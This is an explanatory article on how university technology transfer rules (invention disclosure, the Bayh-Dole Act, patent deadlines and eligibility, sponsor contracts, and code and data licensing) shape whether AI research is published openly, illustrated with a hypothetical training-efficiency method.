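# How university technology transfer rules affect the open publication of AI research

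## How a university result becomes a paper, a patent, a licence or a company

University technology transfer is the process of putting university research into use, most often by licensing patents to companies. In the United States and much of Europe, a university owns most of the inventions its employees make. Its technology transfer office decides whether to patent each invention, which companies may use it, and whether to help start a new company around it. *Academic Technology Transfer* (Contreras, 2022) reports that US universities signed 9,350 licences and options (rights to take a licence later) in 2018.

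Academics, meanwhile, make their careers by publishing. Both publishing and technology transfer fit AI research awkwardly, because much of what researchers produce is neither a paper nor an invention in the ordinary sense. They also produce code, data sets and model weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work). The question is whether technology transfer rules change how much of this becomes public, and whether the effect differs between work that makes AI systems more capable and work that makes them safer.

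Suppose a doctoral student and a professor at an American university, working on a federal grant, find that presenting training examples in a particular order lets them train a language model to the same quality with two thirds of the usual computing. By the end of the year they have a draft paper, a program that orders the examples, a reordered data set and a small trained model. All of this could be online within a week, or it might never be released.

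### Disclosure and assessment

The official route starts with an invention disclosure, which despite its name is a confidential report to the university. At MIT, the form describes the invention in detail and includes supporting data, according to slides from the university's licensing office (MIT, 2024). The office handles over 600 disclosures a year, according to the *Bayh-Dole Bulletin*, the newsletter of the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which lobbies for the current American system.

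A licensing officer then works out what the result is and whether anyone would pay for it. Vanderbilt University's office, CTTC (2024), does a quick first assessment and an in-depth analysis, and says that the two together typically take about two months. Early on, the officer often meets the inventors and asks about their plans to publish. Two months is a long wait in machine learning, where groups often post a paper as soon as they have finished writing it. This gives the professor in the example a reason to go to the office early, but also a reason to skip it. If she thinks of the ordering trick as a finding rather than an invention, she may post the paper without telling the office, which then can't assess the result.

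### Where the result can go

The office often decides not to patent a disclosed invention. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, repeats an industry estimate that university research produced more than 495,000 inventions and 126,000 US patents between 1996 and 2020. That is about one patent for every four inventions, but the share of inventions with any patent is probably lower because one invention can have several. According to Contreras, the usual reason for not filing is that the likely income wouldn't cover the cost, and the university does more for research and teaching by letting the researcher publish. The student and the professor then publish their paper. A competent reader can rebuild the ordering program from a good description, with some effort.

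Researchers might also release the code, which means licensing it on generous terms. According to MIT's slides, the common BSD and MIT licences let the university keep ownership of the software while putting it online for others to use. The GPLv2 licence also requires anyone who passes on a modified version to do so under the same licence.

If the office instead sees a market for the ordering method, it files a patent application and looks for a company that will pay to use it. It files before the paper comes out or soon after, because publication can destroy the right to a patent. A non-exclusive licence lets the university license the method to other companies too, while an exclusive licence gives it to one company alone. According to Contreras, the case for exclusivity is that a company may refuse to pay for product development and clinical trials if a rival can then sell the same product.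 That reasoning comes from medicine. A company could test a cheaper training recipe quickly and at modest cost, so an exclusive licence would benefit the public much less here, and by granting one the university would mostly be choosing which company gets the saving.

A patent licence rarely stops researchers from publishing, because universities generally refuse to give up their staff's right to publish, though they often accept a short delay. However, Contreras points out that US law gives no inherent right to use other people's intellectual property for non-commercial research, contrary to what many academics believe. A machine-learning group at another university could therefore read the paper for free but still need permission to use the method. In 2007, eleven research universities and the Association of American Medical Colleges asked universities to reserve research rights for all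 non-profit institutions as well as for themselves, in a set of licensing principles known as the Nine Points. More than a hundred institutions have adopted the principles, which are not binding.

If no established company wants the method, the student and the professor may form their own. If their company takes a licence to the university's intellectual property, it is called a spinout, and the university usually receives part ownership in return. Google began as a spinout of Stanford. American universities formed 1,080 spinouts in 2018, which received about 15 percent of the licences that universities granted that year.

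The same two people could also found a company without taking a licence from the university. The simplest way is to publish everything first. Once the paper is out, with no patent on the work and the code under an open licence, anyone may build a business on it, including the people who did the research. The university can also waive its rights in favour of the inventors, and MIT (2019) includes a policy on this in its guide to ownership. In either case the founders take their know-how with them, which in machine learning can be worth more than the patent would have been.

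Finally, the result may never become public. The student may take a job, the professor may keep the technique for a future company, or both may judge it unwise to publish. The clauses on academic publishing protect the right to publish but don't require anyone to do so.

### Who owns the pieces

Under US patent law, an invention initially belongs to its inventor. A university acquires title by contract and can lose it through bad drafting, as Stanford did. Mark Holodniy joined Stanford as a research fellow in 1988 and signed a form agreeing to assign his inventions to the university. Stanford then sent him to a company, Cetus, to learn a technique for copying DNA. Cetus had him sign a visitor's agreement stating that he "do[es] hereby assign" to the company any inventions resulting from his access. He worked out a way of measuring HIV in blood there, then refined it with colleagues at Stanford,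 which patented it. When Stanford sued Roche, which had bought Cetus's rights, Roche claimed to be a co-owner. Cetus's agreement took precedence because it assigned the rights immediately, while Stanford's only promised a future assignment. Stanford argued that federal funding gave it the better claim regardless of what Holodniy had signed, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2011.

The case is about blood tests, but it applies to AI more directly than most of the law in this area because AI researchers so often move between universities and companies. If the student in the example spent last summer at an AI company and the ordering idea grew out of that visit, the first thing to check is what she signed there.

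Copyright protects code, with or without a patent, but many universities treat software as "technology" and apply the same policy to it as to inventions. Contreras cites a 2011 study in which software made up about 10 percent of both disclosures and licensing activity. Under the University of Utah's policy, the university owns what staff and student-employees write within the scope of their jobs. They own what they write outside that scope, unless they made "substantial use" of university resources. Faculty keep the copyright in traditional scholarly works, unless they made substantial use of university resources and the work is used commercially.

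So at Utah the student would not own the program if a research assistantship pays her to write it, and the professor would own the text of the paper. Much would depend on what counts as substantial use of university resources, since training models takes a lot of computing, which the university may supply. A visitor, or a student the university doesn't employ, usually has a stronger claim to ownership, though this also depends on what they signed.

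Some European countries long had the opposite rule, called professor's privilege, under which academics rather than universities own their inventions. *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited* (Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari, 2025), a survey of the economics literature, gives this as one reason university ownership came to Europe nearly two decades later than to the United States. Several countries have since abolished the privilege, which lets economists measure the effects of ownership. Most American universities never had professor's privilege. According to *The Evolution of the Role of Universities in the Commercialization* (Townes, 2025), they instead had a strong norm that university knowledge belonged in the public domain, and only about six of them ran formal licensing programmes by the end of the 1960s.

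### What the Bayh-Dole Act changed

The American system took its present form with the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. Before it, ownership of federally funded inventions depended on the agency. Some agencies claimed the inventions, some left them to the university, and others had no stated rule. The standard argument for reform was that the government held about 30,000 patents and had licensed only 5 percent of them. That figure covers everything the government owned, so it is weaker evidence about universities than it looks. But the Act settled who owned the inventions, and nearly every major research university set up a technology transfer office afterwards.

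Under the Act a university may keep title to inventions it makes with federal money, on conditions. The U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights*, the section that sets most of them out, puts them in roughly the order in which the professor's university would meet them:

1. The university reports the invention to the funding agency within a reasonable time after its patent staff learn of it.
2. It has two years from that report to elect, in writing, to keep title.
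3. If it keeps title, it must file a patent application before the legal deadline, or the government may take the invention.
4. The government receives a free, non-exclusive, irrevocable licence to use the invention anywhere in the world.
5. The university shares any royalties with the inventors and, after expenses, spends the rest on research or education.

The reporting duty leaves some room for informal publication. Until 1984, the period for reporting an invention ran from when it was made. Congress then changed it to run from when the university's patent administrators learn of the invention. If the professor posts her paper without telling anyone, the university's reporting period has not begun, though she may well have broken her own agreement with the university. The Act also doesn't push every invention towards a patent. A university can decline title, in which case the agency may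 claim it, and the inventor can ask the agency to let her keep the rights herself. Nothing in these terms forbids a paper. The pressure to hold one back comes from the patent deadlines, which matter only if somebody wants the patent.

The Act sets no percentage for the inventors' share. Stanford gives its licensing office the first 15 percent of net licence income and divides the rest equally among inventors, their departments and the university. On $100,000, the student and the professor would get about $14,000 each. At Rice University, where inventors receive 37.5 percent, they would get $18,750 each. These are decent sums for a student but small compared with industry pay for the same skills, so many AI researchers may well skip the paperwork.

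The most disputed part of the Act is the power called march-in rights. An agency can compel a university or its exclusive licensee to license a federally funded invention to someone else, and can grant the licence itself if they refuse. There are four grounds:

- nobody is taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use;
- there is an unmet health or safety need;
- the university or its licensee is not meeting a federal requirement for public use;
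- an exclusive licensee has broken the rule that products for the US market be made substantially in the United States, or never agreed to it.

GAO counted about a dozen march-in petitions since 1980, most of them about the price of drugs or other medical technologies, and agencies declined them all. The threat has recently become more concrete. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard, alleging that it had breached the Act and moving to use the march-in power against its patents. Lutnick also wants the government to take half the profit from university patents. In February 2026, GAO reported that no agency had ever marched in.

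For AI, the larger limitation is that the march-in power applies only to inventions and leads only to a patent licence. An agency that marched in on the ordering method could make the university license the patent to a rival company, but that licence would not give the rival the code, the data set or the weights.

In July 2026 a White House science report raised the possibility of giving grants directly to scientists instead of to their institutions. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2026) objected that this could make it harder to commercialise the resulting inventions. The change would at least complicate the ownership rules, because the Bayh-Dole Act gives the right to keep title to the organisation that receives the money.

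### What "open" can mean

People call an AI project open when it releases its paper, code, data or weights. The paper explains the ordering method, so a reader can check the reasoning and try to rebuild the method. The code lets the reader run it without rebuilding it. With the data, another group can repeat the training and check whether the saving is real. The weights let someone use the trained model without training anything, but they don't show what went into it. A group can release some of these and withhold the others, and it may attach conditions to what it releases. For example, MIT's slides list Creative Commons licences for data sets, and some of these licences forbid commercial use or modified versions.

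Three kinds of legal protection apply to these materials, and they react to publication in different ways.

| | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers, in the example | The ordering method | The text of the program and the paper | Whatever outsiders don't know, such as the exact settings |
| Comes from | A grant by a patent office | Writing the thing down | Keeping it confidential |
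| After a paper appears | Survives, if the application came first | Survives | Ends for whatever the paper reveals |
| Others may still | Read about the method | Write their own program for it | Discover it independently |

A result can be both patented and published in a paper because a patent also discloses the invention. The applicant has to describe it well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, so once the application is filed, the paper reveals little that the patent won't. Larry Page and Sergey Brin published PageRank, the ranking method behind Google's search engine, in 1998, while the application for the patent that Stanford would own was still pending. Economists call a patent and a paper that disclose the same result a patent-paper pair.

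A trade secret, by contrast, is valuable because competitors don't have the information, and it is protected only as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it from them. The student and the professor cannot publish the ordering method and also keep it as a trade secret. They can, however, publish the idea and withhold the data, or the settings that make the method work well, so that the paper looks open but is only partly so. Model weights don't fit neatly into any of the columns. A company can easily keep them secret, but it is unsettled whether copyright covers numbers that a training run produced.

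How much this affects AI research depends on whether AI patents are worth having. Jaffe and colleagues think it unclear whether patents can protect the returns to innovation in fields that rely on large data sets and machine learning, and they say this calls the Bayh-Dole model into question. American courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, and a method of ordering training examples is close to being one. However, GAO lists computer technology among the fields with many patents from federally funded research, so universities do file in the area. If Jaffe and colleagues are right, technology transfer offices would have less reason to delay papers, which favours openness. But founders would need another way to protect themselves, most obviously secrecy.

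### Capability research and safety research

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research makes them more reliable, controllable or understandable. The ordering method appears to be capability research, since a lab could use it to train a stronger model on the same budget. A test that detects when a model is hiding information from its users would be safety research.

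A lot of AI research serves both safety and commercial purposes. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed it largely to get systems to do what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. It also helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

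The Bayh-Dole Act does not distinguish safety research from other AI research. In practice, technology transfer offices probably treat the two differently, because they look for inventions that somebody will pay for. An office is likely to take more interest in a method that cuts a company's training bill by a third than in a test that mostly finds problems with the company's product, so it would probably leave more safety work to ordinary publication. A result like learning from human feedback would attract the office for its commercial value, and any delay or secrecy that followed would also affect its safety uses.

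## What patent law and research contracts require before publication

Patent law lets researchers publish at any time, but publishing before the university files for a patent can prevent it from getting one. Some countries bar the patent immediately, while others allow a year to file. A technology transfer office that wants a patent will therefore ask researchers to hold the paper until it has filed. A company that paid for the research may also have a contractual right to ask for a delay. The delay for a machine-learning paper can range from none to several months, and it often depends less on the law than on when the researchers first talk to the office.

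### Filing deadlines

In the United States, an earlier publication normally rules out a patent, but under section 102 of the patent statute, an inventor's own disclosures don't count if she applies for the patent within a year of making them. This grace period allowed MIT to patent the RSA encryption method after a magazine described it in 1977.

The grace period covers only what the inventors published and what others took from them. If another group publishes an improved version of the ordering method two months after the paper, before the university has filed, an examiner can cite the new parts against any claim that goes beyond the original paper. Follow-up papers in machine learning often appear within weeks, so a technology transfer office that waits the full year to file risks having such work cited against its application.

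Europe has almost no grace period. Under Article 54 of the European Patent Convention, anything made available to the public before the filing date, in any form and anywhere, counts as prior art. That includes the inventor's own preprint, as well as talks, posters and public code repositories. The only exceptions are for an abusive leak or a display at certain official international exhibitions, in both cases within six months before filing. Machine-learning conferences don't qualify as such exhibitions. Oxford University Innovation, the university's technology transfer company, uses the heading "Protect first, then publish" in its guidance for researchers. Japan and South Korea are closer to the American rule and allow a year, with some formalities.

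American law also lets applicants secure a date quickly by filing a provisional application, which needs a description of the invention but no claims (the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers). Nobody examines it, and it lapses after twelve months unless the applicant files a full application. Applications filed in Europe and elsewhere within those twelve months can use the provisional's date. In principle, an office could file the draft paper as a provisional in the morning and the group could post it that afternoon.

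The provisional's early date covers only what it describes well enough for a skilled reader to carry out. If the draft omits the settings that make the ordering method work on long documents, and the office adds them a year later, they get the later date. In Europe, the group's own preprint would then count against them. A careful office will want a patent lawyer to fill out the draft before filing, which takes days or weeks.

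Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after the earliest filing date. They do not publish provisional applications that lapse, and an applicant who wants protection only in the United States can ask for confidentiality until the patent issues. The 18-month delay hardly matters for university work because the paper nearly always comes out first. It matters more when a company files and publishes no paper, because outsiders may wait 18 months to read about the method, and AI advances considerably in that time.

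### The ordering paper, date by date

Suppose the student and the professor finish their draft in the spring of 2027 and plan to submit it to a conference with a 13 May deadline. Reviewers read submissions in confidence, decisions come in September and talks are in December, which is roughly the calendar of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The group plans to post a preprint on 17 May.

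| What happens before posting | Preprint appears | Delay | Patents still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the office | 17 May 2027 | None | United States, if the university files by 17 May 2028; Europe lost |
| The group tells the office on 1 March, and the office files a provisional on 12 May | 17 May 2027 | None | United States and Europe, with full applications due by 12 May 2028 |
| The group tells the office on 12 May, and the office files two weeks later | 26 May 2027 | 9 days | United States and Europe |
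| The group tells the office on 12 May, and the office spends two months on assessment and a week on filing | 19 July 2027 | 2 months | United States and Europe |
| A sponsor receives the draft on 12 May and uses 90 days of contractual review and delay | 10 August 2027 | 12 weeks | United States and Europe |

The two months are Vanderbilt's usual assessment time, and the 90 days come from a common form of contract. In every row, the group can still submit to the conference on 13 May, provided the sponsor agrees to a confidential submission, so only the preprint is delayed.

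ICLR, another of the largest conferences, doesn't keep submissions confidential. It posts them online soon after the deadline, so submitting a paper there effectively means publishing it. A group that can't file a patent application in time has to withdraw the paper and wait about four months for the next comparable deadline, even if the filing needs only two more weeks.

### Whether the method could be patented

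An office has no reason to ask for any of this unless the patent is worth having. In the United States, the test for whether software can be patented comes from *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling on a computerised scheme for settling financial trades. In *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute v. Amazon.com, Inc*, Dyk (2026), writing for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, describes how judges apply the test. They ask whether the claims are directed to an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. If so, they look for an "inventive concept" that makes the claims significantly more than the idea itself. With software, much depends on whether the claims improve how computers work or merely use a computer as a tool.

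The Federal Circuit first applied this test to machine learning in April 2025, in *Recentive v. Fox*. Recentive had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations show in which areas. The court held that applying established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data is not patent-eligible without some improvement to the models themselves. Crouch (2025) notes in *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas* that the judges were careful to limit the holding, writing that machine learning "may lead to patent-eligible improvements in technology". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December (IPWatchdog, 2025, *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims*).

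In February 2026, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute lost a patent case under this rule. Its patent covered answering questions in ordinary language using case-based reasoning, an established AI technique that draws on records of past cases. *The Recentive Ratchet* (Crouch, 2026) recounts that Rensselaer and its exclusive licensee had asserted the patent against Amazon's Alexa. Rensselaer argued that nobody had used case-based reasoning for language before. Judge Dyk answered that this argument concerned novelty, a separate question, and that moving a known technique into a new field is still an abstract idea. Rensselaer's case was also weaker because its own patent described databases of past cases as well known. The decision is nonprecedential, so it doesn't bind later panels.

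A July 2026 ruling against the company Dental Monitoring, also nonprecedential, applied the same reasoning to medical images. The patents covered the use of deep learning to check from photographs how well a patient's dental aligners fit. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports that the court gave no weight to a requirement to train on more than 1,000 labelled images, because it considered such training conventional in machine learning. The patents also listed suitable off-the-shelf networks, including some from Google and Microsoft.

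Meanwhile the patent office has become friendlier to AI patents. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, decided in September 2025, a panel led by the office's director overturned an appeal board's rejection of a Google application as abstract. *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025), a note by the law firm Cooley, quotes the panel calling that rejection "troubling". The application covers a method for training one model on a series of tasks without losing what it learned on earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, a memo to patent examiners, explains that the claims recited a mathematical concept but were eligible because they improved how the model itself operates. As the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted, the panel left a separate rejection for obviousness in place, so Google still had to overcome that.

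The ordering method looks more like Desjardins than Recentive, since it reduces the computation needed for training. The application would still need careful drafting, because under Kim's memo an examiner should not credit an improvement that the application merely asserts, and the claim has to contain the steps that produce it. "Ordering the examples so as to save computing" would be too vague, while a specific scoring rule for choosing the next example might pass. A defendant could argue that the order of the data, like the choice of data in the dental case, is a conventional part of training. Obviousness would also be a serious problem, because researchers have published work on ordering training examples since at least 2009.

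A safety test would probably be harder to patent than a safety training method. Courts regularly reject claims that amount to collecting information, analysing it and displaying the result, and the Federal Circuit put the dental patents in that class. A method that reads a model's answers, scores them for signs of concealment and reports the score is close to that description. A training procedure that makes a model less likely to conceal things would have a better chance, because it changes the model. The technology transfer office would therefore have even less reason to delay a paper on safety testing than one on safety training.

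By late 2026 the patent office and the courts differed on whether AI and software inventions could be patented. In February Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) described the office as treating AI inventions more favourably than it had in years. The Federal Circuit has continued to reject software patents, including one on digital advertising in October (McDermott, 2026, *CAFC Affirms Win for Hulu Due to Ineligibility of Digital Ad Tech*), though in July it revived part of a case about digital picture frames (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*). On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear two more petitions about the eligibility test (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). None of these court decisions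 concerned a better way of training a model, so a patent on the ordering method might fare better than the ones that lost, but a licensee would be paying for a right that no court has yet upheld.

People disagree about how unpredictable the test is. Patent owners complain that it is hard to apply, and the patent office's director has called the case law "confusing". But Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court’s Patent Drought Leaves Key Debates Unresolved* mentions a study by several academics who concluded that the lower courts have applied the test predictably. If they are right, technology transfer offices can guess fairly well which AI results they shouldn't try to patent.

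The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", but a claim that mentions a computer escapes the exclusion. The harder test at the European Patent Office is obviousness, where examiners count only the features that help to solve a technical problem. Analysing medical images is a technical purpose, while sorting texts by their content generally is not, and an algorithm doesn't become technical merely by needing less computing. In 2022 an appeal board used similar reasoning to reject a Mitsubishi application for a neural network with fewer connections. Britain had its own test until February 2026, when its Supreme Court adopted the European approach in *Emotional Perception AI v Comptroller General*, a case about a neural network that recommends music.

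A method for training language models more cheaply is difficult to patent in Europe, where a preprint also does the most damage to patent rights. A research group that was unlikely to get a patent anyway gives up little by posting a preprint. The decision is harder for medical AI. An American court may well refuse a patent on applying known neural networks to scans, but a European examiner could accept the purpose as technical, so a technology transfer office that hopes for a European patent has a strong reason to delay the preprint.

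### What weak patents do to openness

The university has little reason to hold back the ordering paper. It is unlikely to get a patent that would stand up in court, it has no product to protect, and its researchers benefit from publishing first.

A company with the same result, by contrast, would do much better to keep it secret, since nobody can easily work out the order of a model's training examples from its answers. If the company publishes, rivals get the method for free, and if it patents the method, rivals may read the patent and have it struck down. A professor who is thinking of starting a company is in much the same position, since a full paper with code and data would give away much of what she can offer investors.

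This argument is based on incentives and is incomplete. Companies also seek patents so they have something to trade in disputes, and investors often like to see a filing even if a court might not uphold the patent. If examiners keep accepting claims like those in Desjardins, technology transfer offices will file more often, and some papers will wait for the filing. Some companies might then disclose training methods that they now keep secret. The burden would be small for a research group that talks to its technology transfer office early.

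### What a sponsor can ask for

Companies that pay for university research usually want to see the paper before anyone else does. Contreras's textbook gives an example of a publication clause for a licence, which requires the university to send the company any manuscript at least 30 days before publication. The company may comment, check for its own confidential information, and ask for up to 60 more days to file for patents, which can bring the total to 90 days.

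Stanford's policy on openness in research allows publication to be delayed by up to 90 days for patenting or sponsor comments, but only if there is no reason at the outset to expect the sponsor to suppress or rewrite the paper. The US National Institutes of Health has told its grant holders that a delay of 30 to 60 days is reasonable, although surveys of life scientists have found that some delays are much longer.

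These periods suit journal publishing better than machine learning. A biologist whose paper spends a year with a journal can run the sponsor's 90 days alongside the journal's review without delaying publication. A machine-learning group wants to post its preprint as soon as the draft is ready, so the sponsor's review delays it by the full 90 days. Sending the sponsor an early draft helps if the main result is settled a month or two before the deadline, but groups are often still running experiments the night before.

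A company with a veto can stop a paper from being published at all, rather than only review and delay it. Universities generally refuse to grant a veto, and those that agree to one can lose the export-control exclusion for published research. Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, had signed a contract that barred publication without the written consent of her sponsor, the drug company Boots. She found that cheaper versions of Boots's thyroid drug worked just as well. In 1995 she withdrew the paper shortly before a medical journal was due to print it, and it was not published until 1997.

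A confidentiality clause can give a company a partial veto over publication. The standard clause makes the researchers' freedom to publish subject to the university's duty to protect the company's confidential information. This is a modest limit if the company supplied a chemical sample and a data sheet. If it supplied the training data, computing and access to an unreleased model, a broad definition of confidential information could cover most of what a reader would need to check the result. For an AI group, that definition probably deserves more attention than the number of days the company can delay publication, and it helps if the contract states that the definition excludes the research results.

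Sponsors often get an option to license the results of research they fund. In the textbook's example, the company has 60 days to use the option after learning that the university has filed a patent application, and the two sides then have three months to agree on terms. If they fail, the university may not offer anyone else better terms for a year without first going back to the sponsor. The option doesn't delay the paper, because the 60 days begin only after the university files. But because this wording ties the option to a patent application, it is of little use to the sponsor when the result can't be patented. A company that sponsors AI research therefore has good reason to bargain instead for early access to drafts or for that broad definition of confidential information.

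A company can also secure the rights before there is anything to license. Myriad Genetics, co-founded by the University of Utah researcher Mark Skolnick, paid $250,000 towards the work of his university laboratory in return for exclusive rights to whatever the laboratory discovered about breast cancer genetics. At the time, the laboratory hadn't yet begun to look for the gene it later found. The discovery was still published in journals, but other laboratories didn't have permission to use the gene.

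### The rights universities promised to keep

American patent law lacks a general research exemption because of a 2002 ruling, *Madey v. Duke University*, in which the Federal Circuit excused only use "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". A university that grants an exclusive licence without reserving the right to use the invention can therefore infringe its own patent. *In The Public Interest* (Contreras, 2023) describes how this ruling and a dispute over the University of Wisconsin's stem-cell patents contributed to a meeting that Arthur Bienenstock and Kathy Ku of Stanford called in 2006. The meeting led to the Nine Points document of March 2007, which recommends 31 contract clauses. Columbia University sent people to the meeting but has never signed the document.

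Under Point 1, universities should reserve research rights for all non-profit institutions, along with rights to teach and to share research materials, including software and databases as well as biological samples. Under other points, they should license widely useful research tools non-exclusively, sue only as a last resort and avoid licensees that make most of their money by threatening litigation. The document also warns against promising a licensee all future improvements, because this "may effectively enslave a faculty member's research program".

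To see whether universities did any of this, Contreras compared 118 patent licences signed before the document with 102 signed after it. The licences were signed by 85 institutions between 1991 and 2018. Licences are normally confidential, but listed American companies have to file important contracts with the securities regulator, and nearly all of the licences came from these filings.

| Share of licences that reserve | Before March 2007 | After |
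|---|---|---|
| Research rights for the licensing university alone | 47% | 25% |
| Research rights for all non-profit bodies | 43% | 73% |
| Teaching rights for all non-profit bodies | 32% | 66% |
| The right to pass materials to non-profit laboratories | 40% | 44% |

The large rise in research rights for all non-profits matters for openness because it lets other universities build on a published result as well as read about it. It is less clear whether the document caused the rise. Among universities that signed, the share rose from 48 to 79 percent, and among those that never signed it rose from 40 to 65 percent. Contreras takes the rise in both groups as a sign that the document changed norms across the profession. But all universities may have been moving that way for other reasons, such as the Duke ruling, and a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

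Universities rarely or never adopted most of the other clauses. Only 3 percent of the licences required the company to consult the university or get its permission before suing someone over the patent, although 97 percent required it to give notice. No licence contained the clause against relying on litigation threats. Nearly every university avoided giving away future improvements, but that was already their practice before 2007.

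Only part of this applies to AI. About 83 percent of the licences were biomedical, and the sample leans towards deals that were very important to a listed company. The reserved research right would work the same way for a patented training method as for a patented gene. Contreras regards the right to pass on materials as mainly relevant to drugs and biology, but its wording also covers software and databases, which in AI are often worth more than the patent. Under a typical licence, another university's group could lawfully use the ordering method but would have no assurance of getting the program or the reordered data.

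The Nine Points also recommended letting third parties use a licensed technology to verify its quality, after Myriad had refused to let other laboratories confirm the results of its breast cancer test. None of the 220 licences included a clause allowing this. If a university exclusively licensed a patented AI method without such a clause, academic groups could usually test it under the research reservation, but a commercial auditor would need the licensee's permission.

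## How universities decide on releasing code, data and model weights

Many machine-learning groups never file for a patent, but nearly all of them write code, which their university often owns. They may therefore run into technology transfer rules when they release software. Only the owner of a program can let others copy or change it, even after it is posted online for anyone to read. When the student in the example uploads the ordering program under an open-source licence, she is granting rights that probably belong to the university.

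### What each kind of licence leaves for a company

An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share a program for any purpose. Universities also use more restrictive licences, and the choice of licence affects what a company founded later can sell.

| Licence | What others may do with the program | What a later company can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, BSD, Apache 2.0) | Use it, change it and build it into a closed product, with credit | Its know-how and services, since competitors have the same code |
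| Copyleft (GPL) | Use and change it, but share the source on the same terms when passing it on | A closed product, if the owner grants it a separate licence |
| Non-commercial | Use it for research and teaching | The program itself, under a licence from the university |
| Dual | Choose between a free licence and a paid one | The paid version, if one owner holds all the rights |

A permissive licence gives away the most rights, but researchers can still build a company around the code. The Swiss law firm MME (2025) cites businesses that sell support, cloud services or paid extensions for free software, and the founders of Databricks built their company around code they had released at Berkeley. Imperial College London prefers the permissive three-clause BSD licence (*Open source software licences*).

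Copyleft can let a university publish its code and still earn some income, because a company that wants to distribute a modified version without sharing its changes has to buy another licence. This works poorly for AI training code, because the GPL requires sharing only when someone passes the program on. A company could run the ordering program in its own data centre and sell access to the resulting model without sharing any code. *Software Licensing*, a guide from the Swiss water-research institute Eawag, warns that copyleft can also make a later spinout harder. Once the program includes other people's GPL code, the university needs their consent to sell the whole of it on different terms.

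### Who decides at three universities

The University of Minnesota owns the software its employees write as part of their jobs, but its regents' policy, *Commercialization of Intellectual Property Rights* (2022), accepts that open-source sharing may sometimes be the best way to get a discovery used. The technology transfer office's guide, *Releasing Software*, recommends a "source-available" licence if researchers mainly want colleagues at other universities to use the program. This licence lets non-profit institutions and US government agencies use the code for research and teaching, but lets companies only evaluate it. If researchers want to build a community of developers, the office may recommend an open-source licence, preferably GPLv3, though it also accepts MIT, BSD and Apache.

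Before an open-source release, the technology transfer office checks the terms of any outside funding, looks for patents on what the code does, considers whether a company might want the code, and reviews the licences of any third-party code it includes. The office doesn't normally release code as open source if it implements something the university has patented or applied to patent, but researchers can still release that code under the source-available licence.

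The standard text of that licence bars users from letting AI tools process the software and from using the software to train machine-learning systems. Read literally, this would forbid running the ordering program for its only purpose. A colleague who opened the code in an AI coding assistant would also break the licence.

Minnesota's governing policy, *Reporting Inventions or Software*, last amended in December 2025, gives researchers more freedom than the guide does. They may release software under a common open-source licence if the release is public and every contributor agrees to it and thinks it an appropriate way to get the work used. They must respect their funders' terms and leave patent rights unaffected. The policy offers the office's help but doesn't require its approval or the check that the guide calls for.

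Some open-source licenses affect patent rights. Apache 2.0 and GPLv3 both license the patents that users of the released code would otherwise infringe, and researchers at Minnesota have no authority to license the university's patents. If the professor thinks the ordering method might be worth patenting, she should talk to the office before choosing either license.

At ETH Zurich, the people who wrote the code decide whether to release it. Swiss law gives the institution the exclusive right to use programs that employees write at work, under the *Federal Act of 4 October 1991 on the Federal Institutes of Technology*, and ETH in turn authorises its researchers to distribute them as open source. Wang (2025), in *OSS at ETH Zurich*, a talk on the university's open-source policy, gives the conditions as a checklist:

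1. The leader of the research group approves the release.
2. Authors whom ETH doesn't employ assign their copyright to it.
3. The authors clear any rights that third parties hold in the software.
4. They comply with the licences of the code and data they built on.
5. They choose a licence that the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, recognises.
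6. They comply with export controls.
7. They add a copyright notice and a copy of the licence.
8. They publish the software on a public platform.

The technology transfer office doesn't have to approve anything on this list, but the authors are responsible for getting it right. Wang contrasts this with MIT and with TU Delft in the Netherlands. MIT holds the copyright and checks releases centrally, which means more paperwork but less legal risk. At TU Delft, the authors hold the copyright. ETH authors have less freedom when a company funds the work, because the university and the company then decide together whether to release the software under an open licence, a paid one or both.

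The University of Maryland, College Park, owns the software and data from sponsored research, and its researchers need a waiver of the intellectual property policy to release them under an open licence. According to the university's *Intellectual Property (IP) Policy Waivers*, a waiver for a sponsored project needs approval from the principal investigator (the researcher in charge of the grant), the whole research team, the department chair and the dean before it goes to the technology transfer office and the vice president for research.

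Funders then began to require open release, and in December 2023 the vice president approved a blanket waiver for grants with that requirement. Ball (2023), in *Blanket IP Waiver*, presented it as a way to comply with funders and simplify the process. The principal investigator certifies that the funder requires open release, tells everyone on the project the terms, and asks the office if unsure which licence to use. Individual releases don't need approval, but the vice president can revoke the waiver or make exceptions.

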